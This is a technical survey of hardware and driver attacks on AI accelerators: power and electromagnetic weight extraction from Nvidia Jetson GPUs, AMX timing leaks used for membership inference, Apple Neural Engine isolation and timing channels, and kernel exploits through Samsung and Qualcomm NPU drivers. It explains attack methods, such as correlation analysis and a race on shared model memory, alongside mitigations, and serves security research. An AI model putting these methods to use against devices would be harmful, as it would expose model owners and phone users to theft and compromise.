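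Early attacks on commercial accelerators mostly recovered only a network's architecture. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay ran the smallest version of NVDLA, Nvidia's published accelerator design, on an FPGA. They recovered a small network's layer types and settings with more than 95 percent accuracy, but not its weights.

Researchers have since recovered weights from the GPUs in Nvidia's Jetson boards. Another group used a matrix unit in Intel's server processors to learn which weights are zero and to infer whether a piece of data was in a model's training set.

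### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

Cryptographers use correlation analysis to extract keys from devices such as smart cards, and it can also recover a model's weights. For each possible weight, the attacker predicts how strong the signal should be for many known inputs, then keeps the weight whose predictions fit the measurements best.

The predictions need a rule that links numbers to signal strength. One common rule, the Hamming weight, assumes that the signal grows with the number of 1s in a result's binary form. Another, the Hamming distance, counts the bits that change when a new result overwrites an old one. Going from 3 (0011) to 9 (1001), for example, changes two bits.

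Suppose a chip multiplies an unknown weight by the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the probe measures 21, 20, 29 and 26. If the weight is 3, the products are 3, 9, 15 and 21. In binary these are 11, 1001, 1111 and 10101, which contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones. The attacker makes the same prediction for every other candidate and correlates each set of predictions with the measurements, using the formula with which TPUXtract matches layers. For the guess of 3, this gives

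r = 12 / √(2.75 × 54) ≈ 0.98

| Guessed weight | Products | Predicted number of 1s | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | **0.98** |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | −0.10 |

The attacker keeps 3, but 6 would have scored exactly as well, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. Better measurements would not distinguish the two guesses.

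Four measurements are enough here because the signal has little noise. On a GPU, the right guess may have a correlation of only a few thousandths. Wrong guesses also correlate with the measurements by chance, typically by about 1/√N for N traces. With a million traces that is 0.001, and the highest correlation among several thousand wrong guesses will be a few times larger. The attacker may therefore need millions of traces to identify the right guess.

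### BarraCUDA on two Jetson boards

Companies build Jetson boards, small computers with an Nvidia GPU, into robots, cameras and drones. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) recovered weights from two of these boards, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. They released a preprint in 2023 and published the final version at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025.

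The attacker has the device in hand, can open it and remove the heat sink, and already knows the model's architecture. The attacker also has a second board of the same type to practice on. The attacker must know the inputs and, for 8-bit weights, be able to choose them.

A GPU cannot add up all the products in a layer at once, so it keeps a running sum and adds one or a few products at a time. An attacker who knows the inputs and the earlier weights can calculate the sum so far and then has to guess only the next weight. To find the order in which the GPU adds the products, the researchers disassembled the code that Nvidia's inference software generates. They then changed single weights on the practice board to see when the emissions changed. The probe worked well between capacitors near the chip, where it picked up the GPU's changing demand for power.

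The target was EfficientNet-B0, the smallest version of a widely used image classifier.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
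| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The researchers assumed that every 16-bit weight lies between −5 and 5, which leaves 35,330 candidates. For the 8-bit weights, 300,000 traces were enough on average. But the Orin Nano's 8-bit instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the products to the running sum in one step, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations.

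This problem did not arise in the first layer because its input had a single channel, so three of the four places were empty. In deeper layers, the attacker would have to find inputs for which three of the four numbers are zero. Horvath and colleagues did this for a network with a single fully connected layer, where the attacker sets the inputs directly, but not for EfficientNet's second layer.

Extracting 9,564 parameters at six minutes each takes about 40 days on one computer. A network with 5 million weights would take 57 years, or three weeks on a thousand computers. The researchers thought a full extraction was beyond their own means but not those of a well-funded company or state.

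They judged each result by the true value's rank among the candidates and counted the attack as successful when the true value came first. This is a fair test of a single weight, but it gives no error rate for a complete model. It also turned out to matter that the network's weights were random numbers rather than trained values.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access. That advice doesn't help a company whose customers are the possible attackers. Masking and shuffling would make the attack harder but slow the computation. Horvath and colleagues also suggest a change with less overhead for 16-bit networks. A layer usually adds a constant, called a bias, at the end of each sum. If the chip started with the bias instead, the attacker would have to guess it together with the first weight, which again means 4.3 billion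 combinations.

### Why deep layers resist the attack

Horvath and colleagues expected deeper layers to need no more traces than early ones. A later study by some of the same researchers, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, November 2026), contradicts this. It simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements. Fewer than ten traces revealed a key for AES, the standard encryption method, but 150,000 were not enough to recover every weight of an eight-layer network that sorts small photos into ten classes.

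One cause is rounding. Between 8 and 16, neighboring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the running sum is 8 and the input is 1, a weight of 0.5 gives 8.5. A weight of 0.5005 gives 8.5005, which the chip also rounds to 8.5, so an attacker cannot distinguish the two weights by measuring that sum. The attacker needs other inputs for which the results differ, and for some weights such inputs are rare.

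The data also become less varied deeper in the network, and correlation analysis depends on that variation. A classifier reduces a picture to one of ten answers, so many different pictures produce similar numbers in its later layers. Qaiss and colleagues found that photos like those the network was trained on worked much better than random pixels because they kept more variety in the deep layers.

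In networks with random weights, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth convolution on, because the numbers grew too large for the 16-bit format or shrank toward zero. It got much further with trained weights, so an experiment on random weights may show how a chip leaks, but it is a poor guide to how much of a real model an attacker could recover. Mistakes also carry forward, since the attacker uses each recovered weight to calculate the next running sum.

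An attacker may need only a copy that works about as well as the original, which is much easier to get than an exact one. In the simulation without noise, 5,000 traces were enough for the eight-layer network and 20,000 for the 11-layer VGG-11, but even 200,000 were too few for ResNet-18 (21 layers by the researchers' count). A little noise raised the number of traces needed about a hundredfold. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than 10 million traces, in line with what BarraCUDA needed on the Jetson Nano.

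Nobody has yet recovered all the weights of a trained network of realistic depth from an edge device, but an attacker may not need all of them. Many companies adapt an open language model with LoRA, a method that changes only a small part of the weights. The rest are public, so an attacker needs to recover only the changed ones.

### Tensor cores, and an antenna behind glass

BarraCUDA targeted the GPU's general-purpose cores. Large networks mostly run on Tensor Cores, the GPU's matrix units, which do more multiplications at once, making each one harder to pick out. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) exploits this parallelism on the Orin Nano, where a Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs. The researchers predicted the bit changes in all 16 results, and the sum of these predictions matched the chip's emissions much better than a prediction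 for one result.

The researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces as 100,000 in one place and 300,000 in another. In one example, combining measurements from three moments that involve the same weight reduced the number to about 10,000. The attacker still had to choose inputs that were mostly zeros, which is impossible with a language model because it converts every word into a fixed list of numbers.

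The team also placed an antenna one meter from an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, with a sheet of glass in between. The GPU was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. The researchers assumed they already knew seven weights and looked for the eighth among 5,106 candidates, once in each of three matrices. After 2 million traces, the true value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the last. They describe this as proof that weights leak at a distance, not as a practical attack, and note that metal shielding would prevent it.

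### How timing reveals zero weights

Attacking Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) doesn't require a probe. AMX is a matrix unit in each core of Intel's Xeon server processors, starting with the fourth generation, and it lets a server run neural networks without a separate accelerator. Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *THOR* that AMX's speed depends on the numbers it multiplies. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 clock cycles when none of the numbers were zero, 45,953 when half were, and 38,747 when all were. AMX probably skips some of the work when a number is zero, because the result is zero anyway.

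The attacker is an ordinary user on the same server, who sends inputs to a model and times the replies. The attacker generates a random input of zeros and nonzero numbers, then a second input with the zero and nonzero positions swapped. Suppose the weights are 7, 0, 3 and 2. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) gives two nonzero products, 7 and 3, while (0, 1, 0, 1) gives only one, so the first input takes longer.

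The attacker notes which positions were nonzero in the slower input, then repeats the test with new random inputs. In this example, without noise, a position with a nonzero weight would be nonzero in the slower input three times out of four. The position with the zero weight would be nonzero only half the time, because its value doesn't affect which input is slower. The attacker divides one count by the other for each position. A ratio near 1 indicates a zero weight, and a clearly higher ratio indicates a nonzero one.

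With 64 weights, each position has less influence on the total time, so the attacker needs more rounds. The method identified 60 percent of the weights correctly after five minutes and all of them after 50 minutes. But Dizani and colleagues tested only a one-layer network. In a deeper network, the attacker could not set the inputs of the later layers directly. The positions of the zeros may still help an attacker design inputs that fool the model.

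### GATEBLEED: from a delay to the training data

Chips save energy by switching off idle parts, which is called power gating. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari et al., 2025) showed that Intel's matrix unit, AMX, does this in several undocumented stages. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles if the unit has just been used. After progressively longer pauses, it takes 600, 6,000, 9,000 and then 20,000 cycles, or about 10 microseconds.

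An attacker can use these delays to find out whether another program has been using AMX. The attacker's program shares a core with the model, and the operating system switches between the two. When the attacker's program runs, it times one AMX multiplication. If the multiplication is fast, the model used AMX recently.

This becomes a privacy problem with early-exit networks, which stop before the last layer if they are confident of the answer. Networks tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. The researchers built a language network with 24 layers that could stop after the 12th. An early exit changes how recently the model used AMX, which changes how long the attacker's multiplication takes. The attacker uses that time to infer whether the network stopped early, and from that, whether the example was in the training data.

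The attack used timing to recognize every early exit in the language network and 99.72 percent of the paths taken by a small image classifier. It was less reliable at inferring whether an example was in the training set, with an accuracy of 81 percent. It identified 78 percent of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the others. The errors occur mainly because high confidence is an imperfect sign that an example was used in training, since a network can also produce a high-confidence output for an easy example it has never processed.

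The false alarms matter a great deal when few of the tested examples come from the training set. Suppose someone checks 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data. At these rates, the attack would flag 78 of the 100, along with 1,584 of the other 9,900, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct. NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* suggests that the attack could create liability for companies that trained on data they had no right to use, but a flag on one document would be weak evidence that a company had trained on it.

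Kalyanapu and colleagues also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to one of several subnetworks, or "experts". The choice of expert may reveal something about the text. Their model had two experts, one with 24 layers and one with fewer. When the difference was at least eight layers, the attacker always identified which expert had run. Accuracy fell to 90 percent at a difference of five layers, 69 percent at three, and 46 percent at two, which is no better than guessing. The attack is therefore unlikely to work on models whose experts are all the same size.

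### A probe at the board or a program on the server

BarraCUDA suits a device's owner or a competitor, while the AMX attacks suit a co-tenant in the cloud, who can run them in software without a probe. Software costs less than an oscilloscope, and nobody on site will notice it. Detection programs may also miss it. Three research detectors that recognized most older timing attacks caught GATEBLEED at most 10 percent of the time, even after retraining.

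However, a probe gives the attacker much more detail than timing does. BarraCUDA recovers the value of a weight, while AMX timing shows only that a weight is not zero. GATEBLEED recovers no weights.

The local version of GATEBLEED also requires the attacker's program to share a core with the model, so a cloud company that gives each customer whole cores would block it. An attacker who doesn't share a core could instead time the model's replies, since the language network's response times differed by about 500,000 cycles between training examples and other inputs. But a network that skips half its layers will respond sooner on almost any hardware, so this difference is not specific to AMX.

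Running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) does not solve the problem. The researchers observed AMX's power-saving delays even inside SGX, Intel's TEE for individual programs. SGX encrypts a program's memory, but the program still uses the core's ordinary matrix unit.

### Intel's response and the cost of a fix

The GATEBLEED team reported its findings to Intel between May 2023 and May 2024, and Dizani and colleagues reported theirs in May 2024. Intel confirmed both. One of the GATEBLEED researchers works at Intel Labs, which also helped fund the project.

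In June 2024, Lenovo, which made the test server, released a firmware update that mitigates the versions of GATEBLEED with the longest delays but does not stop the attack on zero weights. NC State quotes Samira Mirbagher Ajorpaz, who worked on both attacks, as saying that hardware flaws "cannot simply be patched with an update". But the GATEBLEED paper reports Lenovo's update and proposes changes to the processor's microcode, the built-in instructions that control how it works.

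The simplest change would be to keep AMX switched on all the time, which would remove the delays that GATEBLEED measures. It should also help against the attack on zero weights, because Dizani and colleagues could measure a significant difference only after AMX had been idle. However, keeping AMX on would raise power consumption by up to 12 percent. Keeping it in its deepest power-saving state instead would use no extra power but make programs up to 35 percent slower.

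Kalyanapu and colleagues prefer to have the operating system switch AMX off whenever it moves from one program to another, so that no program can detect what the previous one did. With fewer than ten switches a second, power use rises and performance falls by less than 2 percent each. At 1,000 switches a second, power use rises by 11.6 percent and performance falls by 30 percent. Switching AMX off also makes every program start with the unit cold, when zero weights affect the timing most.

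## Apple's Neural Engine: access checks, isolation and timing leaks

Programs on an Apple phone or computer usually share a single Neural Engine, so their neural networks lack the separation that a cloud company can provide by giving each customer whole processor cores. Apple has included the engine in its iPhone and iPad chips since the A11 of 2017 and in its Mac chips since the M1 of 2020. It runs vision, speech and language models for the operating system and apps, and processes the scans that unlock a phone with Face ID.

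Apple publishes little about how the engine works. *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) gives a much more detailed account, based on reverse engineering that Apple neither authorized nor endorsed. Bryngelson, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, decompiled Apple's software, converting its machine code back into a readable form, and took measurements on the M1 and M5 chips. Apple does not use either chip in iPhones, so some details may differ on iPhones.

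### From an app to the engine

An app normally accesses the Neural Engine through Core ML, Apple's public framework for running models. Core ML estimates how long each operation would take on the main processor, the GPU and the Neural Engine, adds the time needed to move data between them, and picks the fastest combination. The part of the model assigned to the Neural Engine then passes through four more stages.

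| Stage | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler service | Separate process with restricted access to the system | Turns the network into a program for the engine |
| Daemon | Privileged background process | Opens the engine for apps and manages their programs |
| Kernel driver | Operating system kernel | Checks each program and passes requests to the engine |
| Firmware | Controller inside the engine | Queues the requests and starts the hardware |

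The driver accepts connections only from software with a particular entitlement, a permission that Apple attaches to a program when signing it. Bryngelson scanned the system's programs and found only two with this entitlement, the daemon and a related program that runs for each user. The daemon therefore opens the engine on an app's behalf and returns a handle that identifies the loaded program. The app then sends its inference requests directly to the driver.

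The Neural Engine reads inputs from and writes results directly to the device's main memory. DART, Apple's IOMMU, restricts it to buffers that the system has mapped for it in 16 KB pages. This is the main barrier against an app using the engine to read memory that doesn't belong to the app.

Core ML is not a security barrier. Bryngelson bypassed it by calling the private software underneath, and used the engine from an ordinary program with no special permission. Apple does not support this route, and a system update can break it. The driver still rejected programs that Bryngelson had built by hand, because it loads only programs that the daemon has compiled and signed. An app can therefore choose the network but not the exact instructions that the engine receives.

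### Three checks in the driver

The driver first verifies a cryptographic signature over the bytes of the compiled program. If even one byte has changed, the signature no longer matches and the driver rejects the program.

Next, the driver checks that the system trusts the program's file and that the memory the driver is about to load came from that file. Without the second check, an attacker could submit a valid file, wait for it to pass, and then swap the contents of the memory before the engine used them.

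A program can stay loaded between uses, and another process can attach to it instead of loading its own copy. As a last check, the driver allows this only if both processes have the same developer identifier and code hash. Without this check, one app could attach to another app's language model and to the results the model has stored about the text it has processed so far.

After that, the firmware checks only that the program's sections stay within their limits, do not overlap and have the right types. It computes no hashes and contains no cryptographic code. Apple's secure boot process verifies the firmware itself when the device starts. Since every program arrives through the driver, a second signature check would mostly repeat the first.

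This arrangement is simple and fast, but it makes the kernel a single point of failure. On the M1, an attacker who controlled the kernel could presumably skip all three checks, and the firmware would accept any program with a valid structure.

### Secure mode

Apple wants to keep some data away from the kernel as well, including the scans used for Face ID. That data is handled by the Secure Enclave, a small separate processor on Apple's chips with its own operating system. When the Secure Enclave uses the Neural Engine, the engine switches to a secure mode.

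Bryngelson reconstructed the switch from the firmware and the driver. The engine must first have no work pending. A command then drains anything still in progress and disables the task queues, so no new work can start. The firmware resets the engine by turning its power off and on again. Finally, the firmware's main loop pauses, and the engine passes to its new user. The engine returns to normal work by reversing these steps.

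The Neural Engine is a single physical unit, so Apple cannot reserve part of it for sensitive work. Secure and ordinary programs use the same circuits at different times. A power cycle resets the engine between them, which is meant to stop either from reading data the other left behind, as programs could on GPUs affected by LeftoverLocals. Other programs have to wait during this full reset. Ordinary apps take turns on a shared queue, with no power cycle between them.

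According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, a dedicated hardware controller manages the switch and resets the engine each time. The two accounts are compatible, since someone reading the firmware would see the commands but not necessarily the circuit that enforces them. If only the firmware performed the reset, a firmware bug could prevent it, but a separate controller could still enforce it.

Secure mode has users of the engine take turns, and Apple also uses hardware to keep their data apart in memory. Secure work has its own range of addresses, where a dedicated circuit encrypts the data with a separate key and checks it for tampering.

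### How Face ID uses the engine

When someone looks at a locked iPhone, its front camera system projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face. It records how the dots fall to create a depth map and also takes an infrared picture. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the camera system signs a series of these images and sends them to the Secure Enclave. It also randomizes the order of the captures and projects a device-specific pattern, which makes the system harder to fool with a recording.

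The Secure Neural Engine turns the images into a mathematical representation of the face and compares it with the one stored when the user set up Face ID. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, another neural network checks whether the face is a photo or mask. The phone then discards the images. It encrypts the stored representations so that only the Secure Enclave can use them, and leaves them out of backups.

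On the A11 to A13 chips, the Secure Neural Engine was part of the Secure Enclave. Since the A14 and the M1, both from 2020, it has been a secure mode of the main Neural Engine. Face ID now shares that circuit with ordinary work, so its security depends on how the engine switches between secure and ordinary modes. Apple's page on facial matching still says the matching happens "within the Secure Enclave", which describes the older chips better.

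*Apple Neural Engine Internal*, Wu's talk at Black Hat Asia 2021, traced how an iPhone loaded what appeared to be Face ID's weights. The main system stored the file and passed it to the Secure Enclave, which checked it against a built-in hash, decrypted it with a built-in key and gave it to the program that controlled the engine. The hash prevents an attacker from substituting a network that accepts the wrong face. The key offers less protection, because anyone who can read the Secure Enclave's software can probably find it. Wu read that software using other researchers' tools.

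### Exclaves on the M5

Apple has been moving sensitive functions out of the kernel for several years. *Modern iOS Security Features* (Steffin and Classen, 2025) analyzes the main steps. In 2023 Apple introduced the Secure Page Table Monitor, which has more privileges than the kernel and controls the type assigned to each memory page. The type determines which parts of the system can use that page.

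An exclave is a service whose private memory has a type that the kernel cannot map. It can exchange data with the kernel through pages of a shared type or through a messaging system called Tightbeam. The list of available exclave services is fixed at startup. Steffin and Classen conclude that taking over the kernel no longer gives an attacker immediate control of everything.

The M1's driver already contains a good deal of code for exclaves, but the functions that should load and run a program in one return without doing anything. These functions work on the M5, where Bryngelson found that Neural Engine programs load and run inside an exclave component that the kernel can reach only through Tightbeam. The component can access only seven separate address spaces for the engine's users and 32 regions of memory. Bryngelson did not measure the chips between the M1 and the M5, so Apple may have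 made the change before the M5.

*Methodology*, a chapter in the web edition of Bryngelson's guide, treats the M5 as better evidence about security than the M1. The M5 ran with Apple's usual system protection on, while some M1 experiments required lower security settings.

The exclave blocks an attacker who controls the kernel from directly accessing a program running on the engine. It gives the user's data less protection before and after the program runs. A photo, for example, comes from an app and the result returns to that app, whose memory the kernel can probably still read. Programs on the M5 also still take turns on the engine, so an exclave alone should not prevent one program from detecting another.

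### What a neighbor can learn from delays

Bryngelson repeatedly timed a small matrix multiplication on the M1's Neural Engine. The median time was 152 microseconds when the engine was otherwise idle and 355 microseconds when a second program kept it busy. The engine works on one job at a time, so the first program had to wait for the second program's job to finish. The delay rose when the second program started and fell when it stopped, with no false changes in ten seconds.

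| What else was running | Median time for the observer's job |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 microseconds |
| Heavy work on the engine | 355 microseconds |
| Smallest job tested on the engine | 333 microseconds |
| Job about 64 times larger | 395 microseconds |
| Main processor copying large amounts of memory | 4 microseconds longer than with nothing running |

Having to wait at all causes most of the delay. The smallest competing job adds about 180 microseconds, and making it 64 times larger adds only another 62. The last row rules out ordinary competition for memory as the cause.

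An observer can therefore tell when another program starts and stops using the engine, and roughly what share of the time the program keeps it busy. The delays do not reveal the program's weights, inputs or results, and they indicate only roughly how large each operation is. The pattern might still hint at what the user is doing, because a long dictation would probably use the engine differently from a single photo.

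GATEBLEED used a similar signal to detect early exits on Intel's matrix unit. This would be harder on the Neural Engine because the compiler fixes each program's sequence in advance, and the sequence cannot depend on the data. A developer would have to split an early-exit network into several programs, and an observer would have to notice that one of them had not run. The shortest burst of activity Bryngelson reports detecting lasted 20 milliseconds, which is long compared with many inferences.

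Two cooperating programs could also use the delays to communicate. Suppose one app can read private data but can't access the internet, and another can access the internet but can't read the data. The first could send a 1 by keeping the engine busy and a 0 by leaving it idle. Bryngelson estimates that such a channel could carry roughly 20 to 50 bits per second.

That estimate corresponds to one bit every 20 to 50 milliseconds, the shortest interval the observer can resolve. The actual test was much slower, sending 16 random bits at 0.4 seconds each, or 2.5 bits per second. Fourteen arrived correctly, and Bryngelson attributes the two errors to clocks drifting apart near the end. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about five seconds at 50 bits per second, but 102 seconds plus time for error correction at the speed of the test.

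The M1 is used in Macs and iPads. Continuously observing the engine is easiest on a Mac, where programs keep running in the background, while an iPhone suspends most apps when the user leaves them. The engine has no setting that hides its activity. A developer could group jobs into batches or add dummy jobs so that the engine always looks equally busy, but batching makes users wait and dummy jobs use more power.

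Bryngelson also tested whether the data itself leaked between programs. He ran three programs with different weights at the same time and compared 3,000 results from each with a reference. All 9,000 were correct, apart from rounding errors of at most 0.03 percent, and none contained another program's data. If mix-ups happened at random in more than about one in 3,000 results, at least one would very likely have appeared.

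This is good evidence against accidental mixing, but it does not rule out a deliberate attack. LeftoverLocals required a program written to read memory it had not filled, and a correct result does not show whether such memory still holds old data. On the Neural Engine, an attacker would have to find a network that Apple's compiler turns into such a program. The DART and the driver's checks would still apply.

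### Attack surface and fixed flaws

The long path from app to engine gives attackers many places to send malformed data. In 2021 Wu listed six of them:

- model files that an app or a developer's computer downloads and compiles
- messages from an app to the daemon
- files that an app gives to the compiler service
- an app's direct calls to the driver, which then offered apps three functions
- the daemon's calls to the driver, which could use every function
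- commands from the driver to the firmware.

Wu found three inputs that crashed Apple's model compiler and reported them to Apple, which had not fixed the crashes by the time of the talk. Wu also crashed the kernel by changing one byte of a compiled program after the daemon had loaded its file into memory. This was not a complete attack, because an attacker would first need control of the daemon, but it showed that the driver did not handle damaged programs safely. The driver's check that a program in memory matches its trusted file is designed to catch this kind of change. Apple has not said whether it added the check because of such findings.

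Wu expected more bugs in the compiler, the code that reads program files, and the exchanges between daemon, driver and firmware. Apple has since fixed more flaws in the engine's software. In September 2025, iOS 26 fixed an error that let an app access memory outside the intended area, according to Devicebase's copy of Apple's notes, *About the security content of iOS 26 and iPadOS 26* (2025). In July 2026, Apple fixed a "use after free" error, in which software keeps using memory it has already released, according to its *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026).

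Both flaws affected the iPhone 11 and later models, and Apple says either could let an app crash the system. That is less serious than a flaw in the iPhone's video encoder, fixed in the same July update, that could let an app run its own code in the kernel. It is also less serious than some driver flaws that attackers have exploited in Android phones. However, memory errors can sometimes do more than cause a crash, and Apple's short notes give outsiders little basis for judging these two. Apple may also have fixed other flaws in the engine in those years.

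An attacker can also disrupt the engine without touching the kernel. The *Methodology* chapter describes repeated crashes in the M1's compiler that came faster than the system's ten-second restart interval. An unrelated network that normally compiled in 120 milliseconds then took several minutes, and only stopping the daemon fixed this. The crashes expose no data, but a program that keeps causing them could prevent others from compiling new models.

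### Measuring the engine from outside

A limited search found no published attack that measures the Neural Engine's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or that causes faults in it. This does not mean the engine resists such attacks, since it is a much less convenient target than the chips researchers have attacked so far.

Unlike the Edge TPU, the Neural Engine shares a chip with the main processor, the GPU and many other units, whose emissions mix with its own. In an iPhone, the memory sits on top of the processor, which keeps a probe farther away and adds noise from memory traffic. Apple also locks the software, so an owner can write an app that runs a chosen model thousands of times but cannot easily change the kernel to silence the other units or signal exactly when the engine starts.

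None of these obstacles is decisive. BarraCUDA worked on Jetson chips, which also combine a processor and a GPU. Macs are easier to study than iPhones because the M1's memory sits beside the processor and the owner can lower the computer's security settings. Bryngelson lowered them on a test machine and was able to trace about 1,800 points inside the engine's driver.

The format of the weights would also affect how hard an attack is. The engine mostly multiplies 16-bit numbers, but developers can compress a model by storing each weight as a 4-bit position in a table of 16 values. An attacker who knew the table would have only 16 candidates to test for each weight.

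A program on an M1 Mac can get a crude measurement without any probe by reading counters for the energy the engine has used and the bytes it has read from and written to memory. Bryngelson used these counters to study performance. They cover all programs together, and the engine generally reads a model's weights from memory each time it runs the model, so an observer might be able to estimate the size of another program's model. The engine also has 24 more detailed counters, but Apple's software turns them off for third-party apps.

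Apple's Secure Enclave has defenses against physical attacks. The circuits that handle its encryption keys include protection against power analysis, and monitors stop its clocks if the voltage or frequency leaves the safe range. Apple does not describe these measures for the Neural Engine.

Researchers have bypassed the locked software on some older iPhones. In 2021 a team that included Aydin Aysu, who later worked on TPUXtract, built a toolkit for testing the hardware. According to NC State's *Researchers Develop Toolkit to Test Apple Security, Find Vulnerability*, the toolkit relies on checkm8, a flaw in the first code these phones run at startup. Apple cannot patch that code because it is permanently built into the chip. The toolkit let the researchers control a phone from startup onward, observe activity across the device and remove Apple's security measures.

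iTimed is an attack on Apple's 2016 A10 Fusion chip. The attacking program fills the processor's cache, a small and fast memory, with its own data. It then lets another program encrypt something and measures how long its own data takes to read back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used, which depends on the encryption key.

The A10 replaces data in its cache partly at random, which blurs the pattern. The researchers corrected for this statistically. At best, the remaining search for the 128-bit key was 2^50 (about a million billion) times smaller than with the standard method, and their method needed half as many measurements.

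iTimed did not test a Neural Engine because the chip it studied, the A10, has none. The checkm8 exploit also works on the A11, the first chip with a Neural Engine, but not on later chips. Researchers studying newer iPhones depend much more on Apple, which lends some of them a Security Research Device, an iPhone with fewer software restrictions. Steffin and Classen used one for an experiment with exclaves.

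## Accelerator drivers in Android phones: Samsung and Qualcomm

On some Android phones, an ordinary app could pass its own model straight to the accelerator's driver, whereas Apple's driver loads only neural-network programs that Apple's own software has compiled and signed. If the driver mishandles the app's model, an attacker can use it to get into the kernel and take over the whole phone.

Google supplies Android, but chip makers usually write the drivers for their own hardware. Jenkins (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, pointed out in June that code from many companies can therefore compromise a large share of Android phones. Researchers had studied GPU drivers closely, but perhaps not the drivers for other parts of the chip.

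### How a request reaches the accelerator

An app puts its model and input in a block of memory and calls the driver. The driver reads the model's description, works out where each part is and sends the accelerator a request. On Qualcomm's chips, according to Check Point Research, the driver puts the request in a queue and waits while software on the accelerator picks it up and runs the requested function. On Samsung's Exynos 9820, a small Arm core with its own firmware handles these requests and controls the neural cores (Zhang, 2023, *Attacking NPUs of Multiple Platforms*).

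Copying a large model takes time, so the app, the kernel and the accelerator often share the same memory. The app can therefore change the data while the driver is reading it. A safe driver first makes a copy of every number it relies on that the app can't change, then checks that each size and position is valid. A driver that skips this may write outside its reserved memory and damage the kernel's data. An attacker who controls what the driver writes there can often take over the kernel.

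### Samsung's neural-processor driver

In August 2020, Ben Hawkes of Project Zero reported several such flaws in the driver for Samsung's neural processing unit (NPU). *An iOS Hacker Tries Android*, by his colleague Azad (2020), describes how to turn one of them into an attack on the Galaxy S10.

The driver read the model's description twice, first to count the entries and reserve memory for them, and then to fill that memory. If the app changed the number of entries from one to 100 between the two readings, the driver would write 100 entries into space reserved for one, and the other 99 would overwrite whatever came next in kernel memory.

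The app can keep switching the number between 1 and 100 instead of timing the change exactly. If each reading is equally likely to get either value, the chance of getting 1 and then 100 is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A failed attempt does not crash the phone, so the app can try again. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (3/4)^10, or about 94 percent.

Azad chose another flaw, which did not depend on timing. The driver read a position from the model's description and added a number to the value stored there, without checking that the position lay inside the shared memory. Azad used this to increase a size that the kernel had saved while it waited to finish another task. When the kernel resumed that task, it wrote too much data and overwrote the address of the code it should run next. Azad could then read and write kernel memory and call the kernel's functions.

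Azad tailored the attack to one version of the kernel and stopped while the phone was still somewhat unstable, since the remaining steps no longer depended on Samsung's driver. Azad considered the flaws quite ordinary. A researcher at TASZK Security Labs, in *Da Vinci Hits a Nerve*, had found the same flaws independently that summer and later attacked Huawei's neural-processor driver. Azad also thought that Apple's additional hardware protections would not have prevented the attack from reading and writing kernel memory.

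Samsung released a fix in November 2020, about three months after the report, for phones that still received security updates. It also restricted access to the driver, according to GitHub's *Fall of the machines*. Restricting access may have helped more than the fix, because it also stops ordinary apps from reaching flaws that nobody has found yet. But some Samsung phones had a Qualcomm chip with a different NPU driver, which any app could still open. GitHub's researcher used that driver to take control of those phones.

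### Six flaws in Qualcomm's Hexagon driver

Qualcomm's Hexagon processors process audio and images and run neural networks. Software reaches them through a driver known as adsprpc or FastRPC. On at least some phones, an app that cannot open this driver directly can get limited access through a system service.

In 2024, Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers, received six crash logs from the human rights organization Amnesty International. An unknown program had crashed a phone's kernel while using the Hexagon driver. Four of the logs contained useful information, but Google had no copy of the program. Jenkins (2024) describes the investigation in *The Qualcomm DSP Driver*, published that December.

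One log contained the channel number 1,702,834,303, although valid channel numbers only go up to about 6. Computers often store time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and in that format the number is a time on 17 December 2023. The driver had apparently read a file's timestamp where it expected a channel number. This suggested a use-after-free error, in which the driver was still using memory that it had released and that now held other data.

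Jenkins and a colleague could not tell from the logs which mistake in the driver had caused this, so they searched its code. They found six flaws in less than three months. One would be hard to exploit, because an attacker would have to repeat a call about 4.3 billion times, which takes at least 14 hours. Another could let a program read kernel memory. The driver marked requests from older, 32-bit programs so that it could handle their data differently, but it never removed the mark, and it then used memory addresses from later requests without the necessary checks.

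CVE-2024-43047 is an error in how the driver tracks memory shared with Hexagon. The driver keeps a record of each block of memory that a program shares, and counts how many jobs are using it. When a job ends, the driver lowers the count, and it deletes the record when nothing needs it. But for some blocks, the driver did not store which record a job had used. It searched for a matching record instead, and if two blocks overlapped, it could pick the wrong one. For example, if one job used block A and another used an overlapping block B, the driver could lower the count for B when the first job ended, and then delete B's record while the second job still needed it.

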